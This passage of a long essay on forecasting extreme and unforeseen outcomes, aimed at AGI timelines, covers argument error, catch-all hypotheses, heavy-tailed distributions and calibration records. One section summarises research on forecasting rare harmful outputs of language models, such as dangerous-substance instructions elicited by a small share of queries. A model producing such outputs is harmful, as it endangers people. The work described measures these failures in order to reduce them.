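Nobody has good statistics on errors in risk assessments, so Ord and colleagues used evidence from science and medicine instead. One analysis of biomedical papers estimated that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of them if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Many serious errors never lead to a retraction, so that range is a lower bound. Hospitals get roughly 1–2% of drug doses wrong, even though such errors can be fatal. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of the statistical results contained errors, mostly from rounding and copying.

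Election models offer a closer comparison with forecasting. Ebanks, Katz and King (2023), in *If a Statistical Model Predicts That Common Events Should Occur Only Once*, found that events that should happen once in 10,000 elections under the standard statistical model of US congressional elections happen almost every year. In 2006, for example, Tom DeLay, a Texas congressman who regularly won by 35 points or more, resigned after an indictment, too late for his party to put another name on the ballot. A Democrat won the seat by more than eight points. The standard model uses a normal distribution, which makes such a large deviation extremely unlikely.

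Ebanks and colleagues then built a replacement model that allows for larger surprises and tested it on 14,710 district elections between 1954 and 2020. Its probabilities matched the observed frequencies. Forecasters can therefore correct a model's errors when they have thousands of outcomes to check it against, but they have none for the arrival of AGI.

None of these figures can be used directly as P(not *A*). A survey of published papers counts a rounding error as a flaw, but such an error rarely changes a conclusion. If a forecaster counts every slip as a flaw, P(not *A*) will be high, and P(*X* | not *A*) must be set close to the original estimate because most slips are harmless. Counting only errors that overturn the conclusion gives a lower P(not *A*), but the forecaster then needs to think harder about P(*X* | not *A*).

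### Which way the correction moves a forecast

When an argument puts the probability of an event at one in a billion, almost any other value is higher, so allowing for error in the argument raises the estimate. Allowing for error likewise lowers an estimate that is close to certainty. For probabilities in between, a small chance of error hardly matters, and might move an estimate from 10% to 10.001%. Ord and colleagues agree that, in arbitrary cases, a flawed argument is as likely to overstate a risk as to understate it.

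The correction therefore gives limited support to the claim that models built on the past understate extreme outcomes. It counts against extreme confidence in any model's forecast, including a forecast that AGI is about to arrive.

In *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Alexander (2010) distinguishes internal confidence, which is the probability a model gives, from external confidence, which allows for the chance that the model is wrong. In his example, an election model gives the incumbent a 999,999,999 in a billion chance of winning. Programmers introduce bugs that invalidate their results more often than once in a billion attempts, so a reader should be much less sure than the model's figure implies. How much less depends on what the reader would have believed without the model. If that was 50%, distrust of the model should move the estimate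 towards 50%.

By the same reasoning, a tiny probability can be justified when the possible errors in a model don't favor that outcome over the alternatives. In a fair lottery with a billion players, Bob's chance of winning is one in a billion, and suspecting that someone rigged the draw doesn't raise it, because there is no more reason to think it was rigged for Bob than for anyone else. A forecaster can likewise give a very low probability to AGI arriving on one particular Tuesday in the 2030s, but a very low probability of AGI arriving at any time that decade relies on an argument that could be wrong.

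*Advancing Certainty*, another LessWrong post, argues for tolerating extreme probabilities. It says that anyone who calls a calculated probability too low needs better reasons than those behind the calculation. Pointing to Kelvin is not obviously enough, since today's physicists know about his mistake. Alexander replied in the comments under his own post that today's physicists belong in the same group as past scientists, who also knew about their predecessors' mistakes and planned not to repeat them, but were not always right. The election models support Alexander's view, at least for subjects as messy as politics. Still, it is fair to ask for reasons, and a forecaster can provide them by showing how often comparable arguments have failed.

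Ord and colleagues point out that their own argument could be mistaken. Suppose there is a 90% chance that readers should accept the report's estimate of one in a billion, and a 10% chance that one in a million is right. The average is still about one in ten million, a hundred times the report's figure.

### Adding a second argument

Ord and colleagues argue that more work can help even if every argument might be flawed, because a second, independent argument reduces the probability left unaccounted for. If each argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed and the flaws are unrelated, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million.

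They praise a 2008 paper on the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, for working this way. In it, the physicists Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano argued that any black holes the machine made would evaporate. If that was wrong, such black holes would probably be unable to shed their electric charge, which would rule out the dangerous cases. If that was wrong too, either the black holes would take longer to consume the Earth than the planet will last, or similar ones made by cosmic rays would already have destroyed stars that astronomers can still see.

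Independence is hard to achieve, however. Johnson (2017), in *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research*, recounts how the case for the collider's safety kept changing. In 1999 physicists said that no accelerator in the foreseeable future could make a black hole. In 2001 two teams showed that the LHC might. A 2003 report relied on black holes evaporating, a leading theorist questioned that the next year, and CERN, which runs the collider, commissioned new work. All five members of the group that reviewed safety before the launch came from CERN's theory division. Johnson also describes a magnet that exploded in a 2007 test because of a simple error about the balance of forces. Four engineering reviews had missed the error, which can happen when reviewers have the same training and work from the same drawings.

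Five AGI forecasts that extend the same trend in computing power would all fail if the trend broke, so together they provide little more evidence than one of them alone. A forecast that relies on different evidence, such as the history of other technologies, provides a better check on them.

### Two invented forecasts of AGI

Suppose one model gives a 1% chance of AGI by the end of 2036 and another gives 95%. In each case the forecaster thinks there is an 80% chance that the model is sound. If the 1% model is unsound, the forecaster would put the chance of AGI by that date at 15%, so the overall estimate is

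0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 15% = 3.8%

If the 95% model is unsound, the forecaster would say 30%. That is higher than 15% because some of the evidence that led to such a confident model, such as rapid recent progress, would survive the model's failure. The overall estimate is

0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 30% = 82%

The correction almost quadruples the low forecast. It also more than triples the chance of no AGI in the high forecast, from 5% to 18%. The next table keeps the 80% chance that the model is sound and varies only the chance of AGI if it is unsound.

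| Chance of AGI if the model is unsound | Overall, if the model gives 1% | Overall, if the model gives 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.8% | 76% |
| 1% | 1.0% | 76% |
| 5% | 1.8% | 77% |
| 15% | 3.8% | 79% |
| 30% | 6.8% | 82% |
| 50% | 10.8% | 86% |
| 100% | 20.8% | 96% |

Both columns span 20 percentage points because the assumed chance that the model is unsound is 20%. For the 95% model, every value in the column still makes AGI likely. For the 1% model, the highest value is 26 times the lowest, and the choice between them depends on how likely AGI is if the model is unsound. Nobody can measure that, because nobody can collect a sample of unsound AGI models and count how often AGI arrived anyway.

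### Bounding the number nobody can measure

A forecaster can limit the range by asking what they would believe without the model. For AGI by 2036, they could fall back on Davidson's calculation from past failures and reference classes, which gives a range of 1% to 18%. Using that range as the fallback puts the overall estimate for the 1% model between 1.0% and 4.4%. However, this fallback ignores how capable AI systems have become. It also leaves out anything the forecaster might learn from the way the model failed.

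A forecaster can also list the ways the model might fail. Of the 20% chance that it is unsound, they might assign 8 percentage points to a breakthrough that makes training far more efficient, 7 to a mistake in the data or code, and 5 to an obstacle that the model overlooks. Suppose the chance of AGI by 2036 is 30% with such a breakthrough, 8% with only a mistake, and 1% with an overlooked obstacle. The weighted average is about 15%, the figure used above. These inputs are guesses too, but other people can dispute them one at a time.

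The forecaster can also work backwards from a decision to a threshold, since judging whether a probability is above or below a threshold is easier than estimating it. Ord and colleagues did this for the LHC. If 1,000 expected deaths were the most that anyone should accept, and destroying the Earth would kill 6.5 billion people, the chance of disaster would have to stay below about 1.5 in ten million. Even if the chance of a flaw in the safety argument were only one in 10,000, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They thought that assuming so low a value would require a substantive argument. In the AGI example, suppose a government would start preparing if the overall chance exceeded 5%. With the 1% model, the overall chance exceeds 5% only if the chance given an unsound model is above 21%.

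A flawed safety argument does not necessarily mean danger. A commenter on *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument* objected that the same theory predicts both black holes at the LHC and their evaporation. If the theory is wrong, there may be no black holes, and the chance of disaster falls.

The safety report for an earlier collider, the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in New York State, depended on an argument of about 30 steps that put the risk below two in a billion per year. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of error, the whole argument would have about a 0.3% chance of containing one, far more than the risk it was meant to bound. The argument was in fact flawed, because it relied partly on the Earth's survival so far without correcting for the anthropic shadow. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed this only in 2005, after the collider had been running for five years.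 Their correction lowered the bound to less than one in a trillion per year, so a forecaster can't assume that a flaw in a safety argument always means the risk was understated.

Since so much depends on judgement, it helps to publish an AGI model's output, the chance that the model is sound and the fallback separately, so that readers can substitute their own values. *In defence of epistemic modesty*, an essay on disagreement between equally informed people, makes a similar recommendation. It distinguishes a person's probability "by my lights", say 80%, from their probability after allowing for the views of others, say 60%. If forecasters publish only the final number, someone who combines several forecasts may count the same views twice.

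### When the truth is not among the hypotheses

A forecaster who compares several models can still be wrong if none of them is close to the truth. Nuño Sempere, a professional forecaster, calls this the grain of truth problem in *Memo on the grain of truth problem* (2024). He lists well-known accounts of the future of AI that each missed something important. Robin Hanson's *The Age of Em* (2016) described digital copies of particular people arriving first. Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) expected many specialised systems, but large language models turned out to be generalists. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) described a single-minded agent, whereas Sempere thought AI in 2024 was much more like a tool. His judgment of Bostrom's account looks weaker now that developers sell agents that carry out long tasks on their own, so an account that seems wrong may describe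 something that hasn't happened yet.

Bayes' theorem can't correct for a hypothesis left off the list, because it only multiplies and rescales the weights of the hypotheses already there. Evidence therefore can't raise the weight of a hypothesis that nobody has stated.

Suppose a forecaster assigns weights of 50%, 30% and 20% to three accounts of how AI will develop. An event then occurs that had a chance of one in 1,000 under the first account and one in 10,000 under each of the others. After updating, the weights are 91%, 5% and 4%. The forecaster is now very confident in the first account, even though the event was very unlikely under it, because the event was even less likely under the others.

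The low average probability of the event across the accounts, 0.055%, is a warning that the list may be incomplete. Rescaling removes this number from the final weights, so a forecaster has to check it separately. A low value doesn't prove that the list is incomplete, because detailed evidence is always improbable. For example, any exact sequence of 20 fair coin tosses has a probability of less than one in a million. A better test is to choose a summary in advance, such as the number of heads, and check whether it falls far outside the range the hypotheses allow.

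Sempere suggests several remedies and thinks none is sufficient. A forecaster can state the conditions under which a model applies. Nate Silver, for example, could have said more clearly that his probability of a Biden win assumed a race between Biden and Trump. Stating the condition is a good habit, but it doesn't tell readers how likely the race is to change. Listing more hypotheses helps until the list becomes unmanageable or too vague, and real events often fall on the boundary between two categories. People can also accept that surprises will come and prepare to act quickly, but staying prepared is expensive.

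### Leaving room for "something else"

Bayesians usually allow for the chance that their model is wrong by adding a catch-all hypothesis, "something not on my list", which gets whatever probability the listed hypotheses leave over. A standard objection is that updating requires a likelihood, the probability that a hypothesis gives to the evidence. The catch-all makes no predictions, so it seems to have no definite likelihood.

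In the example of the three accounts, suppose the forecaster had kept 10% for a catch-all and shared the other 90% among the accounts in the same proportions. After the surprising event, the catch-all's weight would fall to 2% if it had made the event 0.01% likely, but rise to 95% if it had made the event 10% likely. So the objection is right that the new weight has no definite value.

The forecaster doesn't need an exact likelihood for the catch-all to judge whether it gains probability. It gains if it made the event more likely than the listed accounts did on average, which here means more than 0.055% likely. It is easy to believe that it did when the listed accounts have all failed badly. When they have predicted well, the catch-all can't gain much, whatever its likelihood. If they had made the event 50% likely on average, a catch-all that made it certain would rise only from 10% to 18%.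 The missing likelihood therefore matters most just after the listed accounts have failed.

Some philosophers question, more fundamentally, whether a person can have a belief about possibilities they can't describe. In *Beyond Uncertainty*, Steele and Stefánsson (2021) use the example of a tenant deciding whether to buy a home. The tenant has considered that the rent might go up or stay the same, then realises that the landlord might sell. They call this expansion, because the new possibility is incompatible with everything on the original list. Later the tenant realises that interest rates might change, which divides the existing possibilities more finely. They call this refinement. Bayesian updating can't produce an expansion, because the tenant had not assigned any probability to a sale before thinking of it.

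One proposed rule for such cases, Reverse Bayesianism, keeps the ratios between the probabilities of the old possibilities fixed. If the tenant had put 60% on a higher rent and 40% on the same rent, and now gives a sale 20%, the others shrink to 48% and 32%. Steele and Stefánsson reject this as a general requirement because a new possibility can change how likely the old ones are relative to each other. A landlord who might sell may need money, and so be more likely to raise the rent. Similarly, a new kind of training method may make early dates more plausible relative to late ones, so a forecaster who hears of one shouldn't just scale everything else down by the same proportion.

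They also doubt that anyone can grasp a catch-all for every other way the world might be. De Canson argues in *The Nature of Awareness Growth* that the case against such catch-alls fails, and that ordinary Bayesian reasoning can handle new possibilities because becoming aware of one is always a kind of refinement. On her view, the tenant's realisation would divide "something else" into "the landlord sells" and whatever remains.

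The dispute makes little practical difference to someone who already suspects that the list is incomplete. Steele and Stefánsson accept a more modest catch-all for that person, covering the possibilities the person thinks the list may have missed. Radical technological change is one of their main examples of when to expect such gaps. In the late 1960s, when scientists first sent data between computers the size of small houses, few people foresaw pocket computers with access to most human knowledge.

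Forecasters can use past experience to help set the size of the catch-all, for instance by counting how often earlier lists of scenarios for a technology left out what actually happened. This takes deliberate effort because people tend to give "all other causes" too little probability when a list looks complete. A forecaster who reserves 10% for unlisted possibilities still has to decide how much of that 10% leads to AGI by 2036. If all of it did, the forecast would be ten percentage points higher than if none of it did.

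## Deciding how much probability to put on extreme outcomes

A forecaster who has listed every possible outcome still has to decide how quickly probability should fall towards the extremes. Suppose someone knows how late ten earlier data centres opened and wants the chance that the next one will be extremely late, meaning more than four standard deviations above the average delay. The standard deviation measures how widely values spread around their average. The usual shortcut is to fit a normal curve to the ten delays and treat its average and standard deviation as exact, which gives a chance of 0.003%, or about 1 in 32,000.

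But ten observations give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation. If the delays follow a normal curve and the sample's standard deviation is *s*, the 95% range for the true standard deviation is 0.69*s* to 1.83*s*. If it is 1.83*s*, a delay 4*s* above the average is only 2.2 true standard deviations from it, and the chance of a delay at least that long is 1.4%. If it is 0.69*s*, the chance is about three in a billion. Averaging the chance over the plausible standard deviations gives a far higher figure than the shortcut does, because a larger spread adds much more to a tiny probability than a smaller spread can take away.

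To average over every possible spread, the forecaster gives equal initial weight to equal proportional changes in the standard deviation, updates those weights on the ten delays, and adds up the normal curves in proportion. The result is Student's t distribution. For a value *x*, measured in sample standard deviations from the average, its height is proportional to

(1 + *x*²/*ν*)^(−(*ν* + 1)/2)

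where *ν*, the "degrees of freedom", is the number of observations minus one. With ten observations the curve eventually falls like 1/*x*^10, far more slowly than the normal curve's e^(−*x*²/2). The chance of exceeding four standard deviations is now 0.16%, or 1 in 640, about 49 times the shortcut's figure. Allowing for error in the average as well raises it to 0.21%.

All the extra probability comes from not knowing the spread of the delays, not from assuming that data centres are prone to extreme ones. That extra probability shrinks as data accumulate. With 100 observations, Student's t gives 0.006%, only twice what a normal curve gives. But if the delays don't follow a normal curve, the calculation can still badly understate the extremes.

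### Errors on errors

In *Branching epistemic uncertainty and thickness of tails*, Taleb and Pasquale Cirillo apply this kind of averaging repeatedly. They start with a normal curve whose standard deviation is σ. The estimate of σ could be wrong by some proportion ε, so they replace the curve with an average of two, one with standard deviation σ(1 + ε) and one with σ(1 − ε). But ε is also an estimate and might be too high or too low, so they split each curve in two again, which makes four. After *n* rounds there are 2^*n* curves. If ε is the same in every round, the variance (the square of the standard deviation) grows to σ²(1 + ε²)^*n*.

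The extremes gain the most. After 25 rounds with an error of 10% in each, the chance of exceeding 3σ is 8.6 times the normal figure, and the chance of exceeding 5σ is about 5,300 times. With an error of 1%, the same ratios are only 1.09 and 1.9. (The paper's captions swap the two error rates.)

The variance therefore depends heavily on how large the errors are and whether they shrink. If they stay constant and the rounds never end, the variance grows without limit, however small ε is. That would be useless as general advice, because it would make even a forecast of tomorrow's temperature infinitely wide. If the first error is 20% and each later one is 90% as large as the one before, the variance levels off at 1.23σ², and extreme outcomes remain moderately more likely than under a normal curve. Taleb and Cirillo accept that a forecaster may stop after a few rounds, provided the forecaster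 admits that this is a choice. They see no problem with stopping where a track record has already revealed the errors.

Their general rule, that forecasters should expect more extremes than the past shows, follows for someone who has put a single best estimate of σ into a normal curve. It doesn't follow for someone who has used Student's t, or who has widened their ranges after seeing how often earlier forecasts missed, because those forecasts already allow for error. The argument also assumes that the estimate of σ is right on average. An engineer who habitually overstates σ to be safe may already be giving the extremes too much probability.

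### When the average loss is infinite

In 2009 the economist Martin Weitzman showed, in what he called the "dismal theorem", how much can depend on the shape of a probability distribution's tail. He considered how much people today should give up to provide one extra unit of consumption in a future that climate change might ruin. Suppose consumption changes by a factor of e^*y*, where *y* is uncertain. In a standard economic model, an extra unit is worth more to poorer people, in proportion to e^(−*ηy*), where *η* measures aversion to risk. If *y* follows a normal distribution, the unit's average value is finite. But if people must learn the spread of *y* from limited data, *y* follows something like a Student's t distribution. As *y* becomes very negative, its probability then falls only like a power of *y*, while the value of the extra unit rises exponentially. The average value is therefore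 infinite, so people should apparently give up almost anything to provide the extra unit.

William Nordhaus, another climate economist, replied that the theorem holds only if the tail is heavy enough and the value of an extra unit of consumption rises without limit as consumption approaches zero. The second condition implies that a society should pay almost any amount to remove even a tiny risk of total ruin, which no society does. Nordhaus also argued that people can learn and change policy before the worst outcomes arrive.

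Weitzman recognised that a limit on the harm, such as a finite value for the survival of civilisation, makes the answer finite. But the answer then depends heavily on that limit, which climate records cannot determine. The theorem is therefore a poor argument for unlimited spending on any particular catastrophe, including one caused by AI. It does show that two analysts who agree about every ordinary outcome can reach very different decisions because they treat unprecedented outcomes differently.

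### Extrapolating from the largest events on record

Extreme value theory is a branch of statistics for estimating the chance of events larger than any in the data. Hydrologists use it to estimate floods that might happen once in a thousand years from a century of river levels. The forecaster chooses a high threshold, *u*, and studies only the values above it. For a wide range of distributions, if the threshold is high enough, the chance that such a value exceeds *u* by more than *y* is approximately

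(1 + *ξy*/*β*)^(−1/*ξ*)

Here *β* sets the scale and *ξ* sets the shape. If *ξ* is positive, the tail is heavy. If *ξ* is zero, the formula becomes e^(−*y*/*β*), and if it is negative, the values have an upper limit.

The probability of extreme values depends strongly on *ξ*. The chance that a value above the threshold exceeds it by more than ten times *β* is 0.005% if *ξ* is 0, 0.4% if it is 0.2 and 2.8% if it is 0.5. With 50 values above the threshold and a best estimate of 0.2, the 95% range for *ξ* runs from about −0.13 to 0.53. The data would then be consistent with any chance from zero to 3%.

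In *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, Clauset and Woodard (2012) used a related method to ask whether the attacks of September 11, 2001 were a statistical outlier. Their database recorded 13,274 deadly attacks worldwide between 1968 and 2007. They removed the New York attacks, which it listed as killing 2,749 people, so the largest remaining event killed about 500. They fitted curves to the attacks that killed at least ten people, and repeated this on thousands of random resamples of the data to allow for error in the fit.

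One of their curves was a power law, under which attacks at least ten times as deadly are about 25 times rarer. It gave each deadly attack about a 1 in 37,000 chance of killing 2,749 people or more. Over 13,274 attacks, that adds up to a 30% chance of at least one:

1 − (1 − 1/37,000)^13,274 ≈ 30%

A log-normal curve, which falls faster at the extreme, gave 11%, and a third type gave 19%. Estimating the power law's threshold from the data gave 35%, with a 90% range of 18% to 67%. Statistical tests did not show which curve was right. All the estimates support the conclusion that an attack of that size was not a freak event, but they differ by a factor of three.

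Clauset and Woodard also made forecasts for 2012 to 2021. If deadly attacks continued at about 2,000 a year, the chance of another on that scale was 19% to 46%, depending on the curve. At 400 a year it was 4% to 12%, and at 10,000 a year it was 64% to 94%. The number of attacks therefore mattered at least as much as the shape of the tail, and a curve fitted to the sizes of attacks can't predict how many there will be. They state that their method assumes a stable process, and that this assumption is unlikely to hold in the long run.

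White (2013), in *Discussion of "Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events"*, shows how badly the assumption that past rates will continue can fail. Nobody had assassinated a US president by 1864, so a simple projection of the record would have predicted no assassinations over the next 40 years, but there were three. White calculates that a projection made in 1902 from the previous 40 years would have predicted five in the twentieth century, but only one more president was assassinated after that date. Both projections were wrong because politics and security had changed.

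Clauset and Woodard's reply to their critics, *Rejoinder of "Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events"* (2014), stresses that the sizes of terrorist attacks follow a remarkably smooth pattern worldwide, even though each attack depends on local accidents. This pattern is a good reason to think small attacks contain information about large ones, but a weaker reason to trust the estimated probability of a large attack after a change in weapons or in who is using them.

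### Forecasting rare failures of language models

AI developers face a similar problem because they may test a language model on thousands of queries before releasing it to users who send billions. According to *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026), even OpenAI's simulations of real use are less informative about rarer behaviours.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes an attempt by researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere to forecast such failures from tests in which none had yet occurred. A model can answer the same query in different ways, so a query that usually gets a refusal may get a dangerous answer once in a thousand attempts. The researchers estimate the probability of a dangerous answer, *p*, for each test query and extrapolate from the ten highest values.

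One way to estimate the risk from rare queries is to assume that each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies −ln *p* by a constant, where *p* is the probability that the worst query produces a dangerous answer. Suppose the worst query in 100 produces a dangerous answer 0.01% of the time, and the worst in 1,000 does so 0.1% of the time. Then −ln *p* has fallen by a quarter, from 9.2 to 6.9. If it falls by another quarter with each tenfold increase, the worst query in 10,000 will produce a dangerous answer 0.6% of the time, and the worst in 100,000 about 2% of the time.

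Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions for making dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used between 100 and 1,000 queries to predict the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and too low 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fitted a normal curve to all the scores instead of a line to the highest ones, was too low 72% of the time. This is direct evidence that a curve fitted mostly to ordinary cases can fall off too fast, and that concentrating on the largest values can correct this. The better method's errors still averaged a factor of about 50, because some forecasts were far off.

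The test queries and the "deployment" queries came from the same source, so the experiment did not check what happens when users behave differently. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) examined this weakness. If one prompt in 100 million makes a model misbehave, a test of a million prompts will probably miss it, but ten billion prompts from users will include about a hundred like it. If such prompts differ in kind from the rest, the highest test scores are little help in predicting their effects. Schwarzer and Niekum also tried the same method on real user prompts marked as toxic, counting a reply as a failure if it began with an offensive word. The method underestimated the worst case for all eleven models they tried.

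Their remedy was to train the models so that rare failures follow the line more closely. Mild training of this kind reduced the squared forecast error on the toxic prompts by a factor of about three. The method works only for kinds of failure that appear in the training data, and it was tested only on models with at most 8 billion parameters, far fewer than the largest systems have.

The same limitation applies to more encouraging results. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes reliable forecasts of the worst case among unseen queries. The data were 25 paraphrases of each of 309 harmful requests, split at random into a test set (30%) and a simulated deployment set (70%). With that many paraphrases, almost every request in the deployment set would also have appeared in the test set in different words. Methods can also err on the high side. *Estimating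 Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) finds that, for a technique based on a model's internal activations, errors on rare outputs are mainly overestimates.

### Extremes with causes of their own

Didier Sornette, a physicist who studies financial crises, thinks that many of the largest events, which he calls "dragon kings", don't belong on the same curve as the others. An earthquake fault or a market may produce events of many sizes through one mechanism, while an additional mechanism amplifies the largest. If people put out every small forest fire, for example, dead wood builds up until a fire starts that nobody can control. A curve fitted to the small fires would underestimate the chance of a fire that large.

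Sornette's view is more hopeful than Taleb's, because extreme events that have their own mechanism may also have their own warning signs. As some systems approach a tipping point, they recover more slowly from small disturbances and fluctuate more widely. Engineers have used related methods to predict when pressure tanks on the Ariane rocket would rupture. Under a pure power law, a giant event would begin the same way as a minor one, so there would be no such signs.

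A forecaster can look for dragon kings by fitting a curve to the other events and checking whether the largest one is extremely improbable under it. Clauset and Woodard's results count against calling September 11 a dragon king, because their curves gave an attack of that size a chance of 11% or more. Researchers have claimed that the largest nuclear accidents and stock-market crashes are dragon kings because they lie well above the fitted curve. These tests depend on the choice of curve, however, so an event can look exceptional just because the curve was wrong.

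Warning signs are easier to find after a crisis than before one. Testing whether a sign is reliable requires counting how often it appeared without a crisis following. For a new technology there may be no earlier crises to count, so a forecaster needs to understand the mechanism. If AI systems began to speed up AI research, for instance, that feedback could make progress faster than any curve fitted to earlier progress would predict, but a forecaster could not tell from the curve whether the feedback was strong enough to do so.

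### How often past ranges were too narrow

Records from science and forecasting can show how often people's ranges are too narrow, which theory alone cannot. Physicists have repeatedly measured constants such as the speed of light and published an estimate of the possible error each time, so those estimates can be checked against later measurements. In *Assessing uncertainty in physical constants*, Henrion and Fischhoff (1986) compared historical measurements and recommended values and found that the published error estimates were consistently too small. They noted that this resembled the overconfidence found in psychological research. When experimenters ask people for ranges that they are 98% sure contain the true values, 20% to 45% of those values typically fall outside.

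Bailey's much larger study, *Not Normal* (2016), covered 41,000 measurements of 3,200 quantities in medicine, physics and comparisons between laboratories. Bailey paired measurements of the same quantity and divided the difference between them by their combined stated uncertainty. If scientists judged their uncertainties well and errors followed a normal curve, about a third of pairs would differ by more than their combined uncertainty, and almost none by more than five times that amount.

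| Type of measurement | Differ by more than 1 unit | More than 2 | More than 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons between laboratories | 58% | 35% | 12% |
| Medicine | 47% | 18% | 2.0% |
| Particle physics | 41% | 16% | 2.4% |
| Nuclear physics | 38% | 16% | 3.3% |
| Stable particles (a subset of particle physics) | 31% | 9.1% | 0.7% |
| Normal curve | 32% | 4.6% | 0.00006% |

Measurements of stable particles, which are comparatively easy to study, disagreed by more than one unit almost exactly as often as a normal curve predicts, but by more than five units about 12,000 times as often as it predicts. Someone who checked only the middle of the distribution would have concluded that the uncertainties were well judged. So a forecaster's good calibration on everyday outcomes is little evidence that their probabilities for extreme outcomes are right.

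Some large errors came from causes that nobody had considered. Physicists ran a particle collider near Geneva for five years before learning that electric current leaking from local railway lines was disturbing its magnets. Scientists look hard for such effects but tend to notice only those larger than the expected uncertainty. Bailey also suspects that expectations make some published results agree too well. The comparisons between laboratories, where participants didn't know what answer to expect, had the heaviest tails.

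Some disagreements were much closer to normal. When six experienced national laboratories measured physical standards such as length and mass, their disagreements followed a Student's t curve with about ten degrees of freedom. When the same laboratories measured the chemical content of samples, such as the mercury in salmon, the curve had about two degrees of freedom, as heavy-tailed as the rest, so skill alone did not prevent heavy tails. A plausible explanation is that measuring a physical standard is a more controlled task, with fewer unknown sources of error.

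Forecasting competitions also test whether forecasters' ranges are wide enough. In the M4 competition of 2018, Spyros Makridakis and colleagues asked entrants to forecast 100,000 time series, mostly from business and economics, and to give ranges that would contain the outcome 95% of the time. A simple benchmark that repeated the last observed value produced ranges that contained about 86% of outcomes. Most entries also understated the uncertainty, but the two most accurate ones came within about one percentage point of the 95% target. One combined a traditional statistical method with a neural network, and the other averaged several standard methods, using weights learned from a large collection of series.

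These successful forecasts extended no more than six years ahead, and a 95% range gives little information about events with a 1 in 10,000 chance. Their success still shows that forecasts based on past data are not necessarily too narrow.

Technology costs are a closer comparison with AI. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, collected cost data on 53 technologies, pretended at each point not to know what came next, and compared simple forecasts with what happened. In their model, the logarithm of a technology's cost changes each year by a steady trend plus a random shock, and the shocks accumulate. If the shocks are independent with standard deviation *K*, and the forecaster estimates the trend from *m* yearly changes, a forecast *t* years ahead has an error variance of

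*K*²(*t* + *t*²/*m*)

The forecast range should account for both future shocks and error in the estimated trend. With seven years of data and a ten-year forecast, error in the trend contributes more uncertainty than future shocks, and leaving it out would make the range 36% too narrow. This matters for AI because many measures of its progress go back only a few years.

The size of the forecast errors matched Farmer and Lafond's model well once they allowed shocks in neighbouring years to be correlated. The errors included those from trends that broke, so the forecast ranges took such breaks into account. The method could give usable probabilities, such as a roughly 5% chance that solar panels would cost as much in 2030 as in 2013. By contrast, experts' forecasts of the cost of American nuclear power were too low by a factor of about three for several decades.

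A later paper on many of the same technologies, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), tests whether forecasts based on total past production are more accurate than forecasts based on time. The two methods usually erred in the same direction and by similar amounts, so agreement between them would have been weak evidence that either was right. The data cover only technologies that lasted long enough to have a cost history, which may make progress look steadier than it is.

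These records suggest that ranges based on past data tend to be too narrow when people derive them from how closely a model fits that data or from a list of known errors. Farmer and Lafond cite earlier research that found the same for ranges based on a model's fit. Ranges do much better when people build them from the errors of real or simulated forecasts on many similar cases, because those errors already include shocks, broken trends and mistakes that nobody listed. The election model that Ebanks and colleagues checked against thousands of races did well for a similar reason.

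Setting a range from past cases works only as long as new cases resemble the old ones, and only for outcomes common enough to appear in the record. A forecaster could set a range for the cost of computing in 2030 this way. The arrival of transformative AI has no comparable record, so the forecaster has to use judgement to decide how much wider to make the range.

### Rare events that people experience and rare events that people read about

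People can put too much or too little probability on extreme outcomes. In 2004 the psychologist Ralph Hertwig and colleagues asked students to choose between gambles. Some students read the exact outcomes and probabilities. Others saw two unlabelled buttons on a screen and could press each as often as they liked to see what it paid before making one choice that counted.

Students who read the probabilities acted as if the rare outcome were more likely than it was, while those who learned by pressing buttons acted as if it were less likely. One choice was between a certain loss of 3 points and a 10% chance of losing 32. The gamble was slightly worse on average, and 36% of readers took it, compared with 72% of button-pressers. When the same numbers were gains, the pattern reversed, and 48% of readers took the gamble, compared with 20% of button-pressers.

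Much of the second effect comes from small samples. A typical student pressed each button only seven or eight times. An outcome with a 10% chance fails to appear in seven attempts 48% of the time, so many students had probably never seen the large loss. Craig Fox and Liat Hadar argued in 2006 that this sampling error explains most of the difference, even if people have no special tendency to neglect rare events they have seen. If so, the students were in the same position as a forecaster whose record contains no example of the event.

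Someone who uses AI systems every day without trouble is learning from experience and may give too little weight to a disaster that has not happened, while someone who reads a detailed scenario of one is learning from description and may give it too much. We can't tell from the experiments which of them is closer to the truth, because Hertwig and colleagues knew the real probabilities in their experiments and nobody knows the real probability of an AI disaster.

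## Looking for the events that a model leaves out

A forecaster's range covers only the outcomes that the model can express, however wide the range is. Finding the others takes a deliberate search, because people seldom notice what a list leaves out. In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) tested this with a fault tree, a diagram that sorts the things that can go wrong with a system into branches. Theirs showed why a car might not start and had seven branches: the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition system, other engine problems, vandalism, and "all other problems".

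Participants estimated what share of starting failures belonged to each branch. Students who saw the full tree put about 8% under "all other problems". Another group saw a tree without the branches for the starting system, the ignition system and vandalism, which the first group had given 39% in total. Their figure for "all other problems" should have been about 47%, but it was 14%. When the researchers instead removed the branches for the battery, the fuel system and other engine problems, the figure should have been 61%, but it was 23%. Experienced mechanics did better, but their figure still rose only about half as much as it should have. People also gave a branch more total weight when the researchers split it in two.

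The experiment shows that the groups' answers were inconsistent, but only repair records could show which group was closer to the truth. A forecaster therefore can't assume that a longer list always gives better probabilities.

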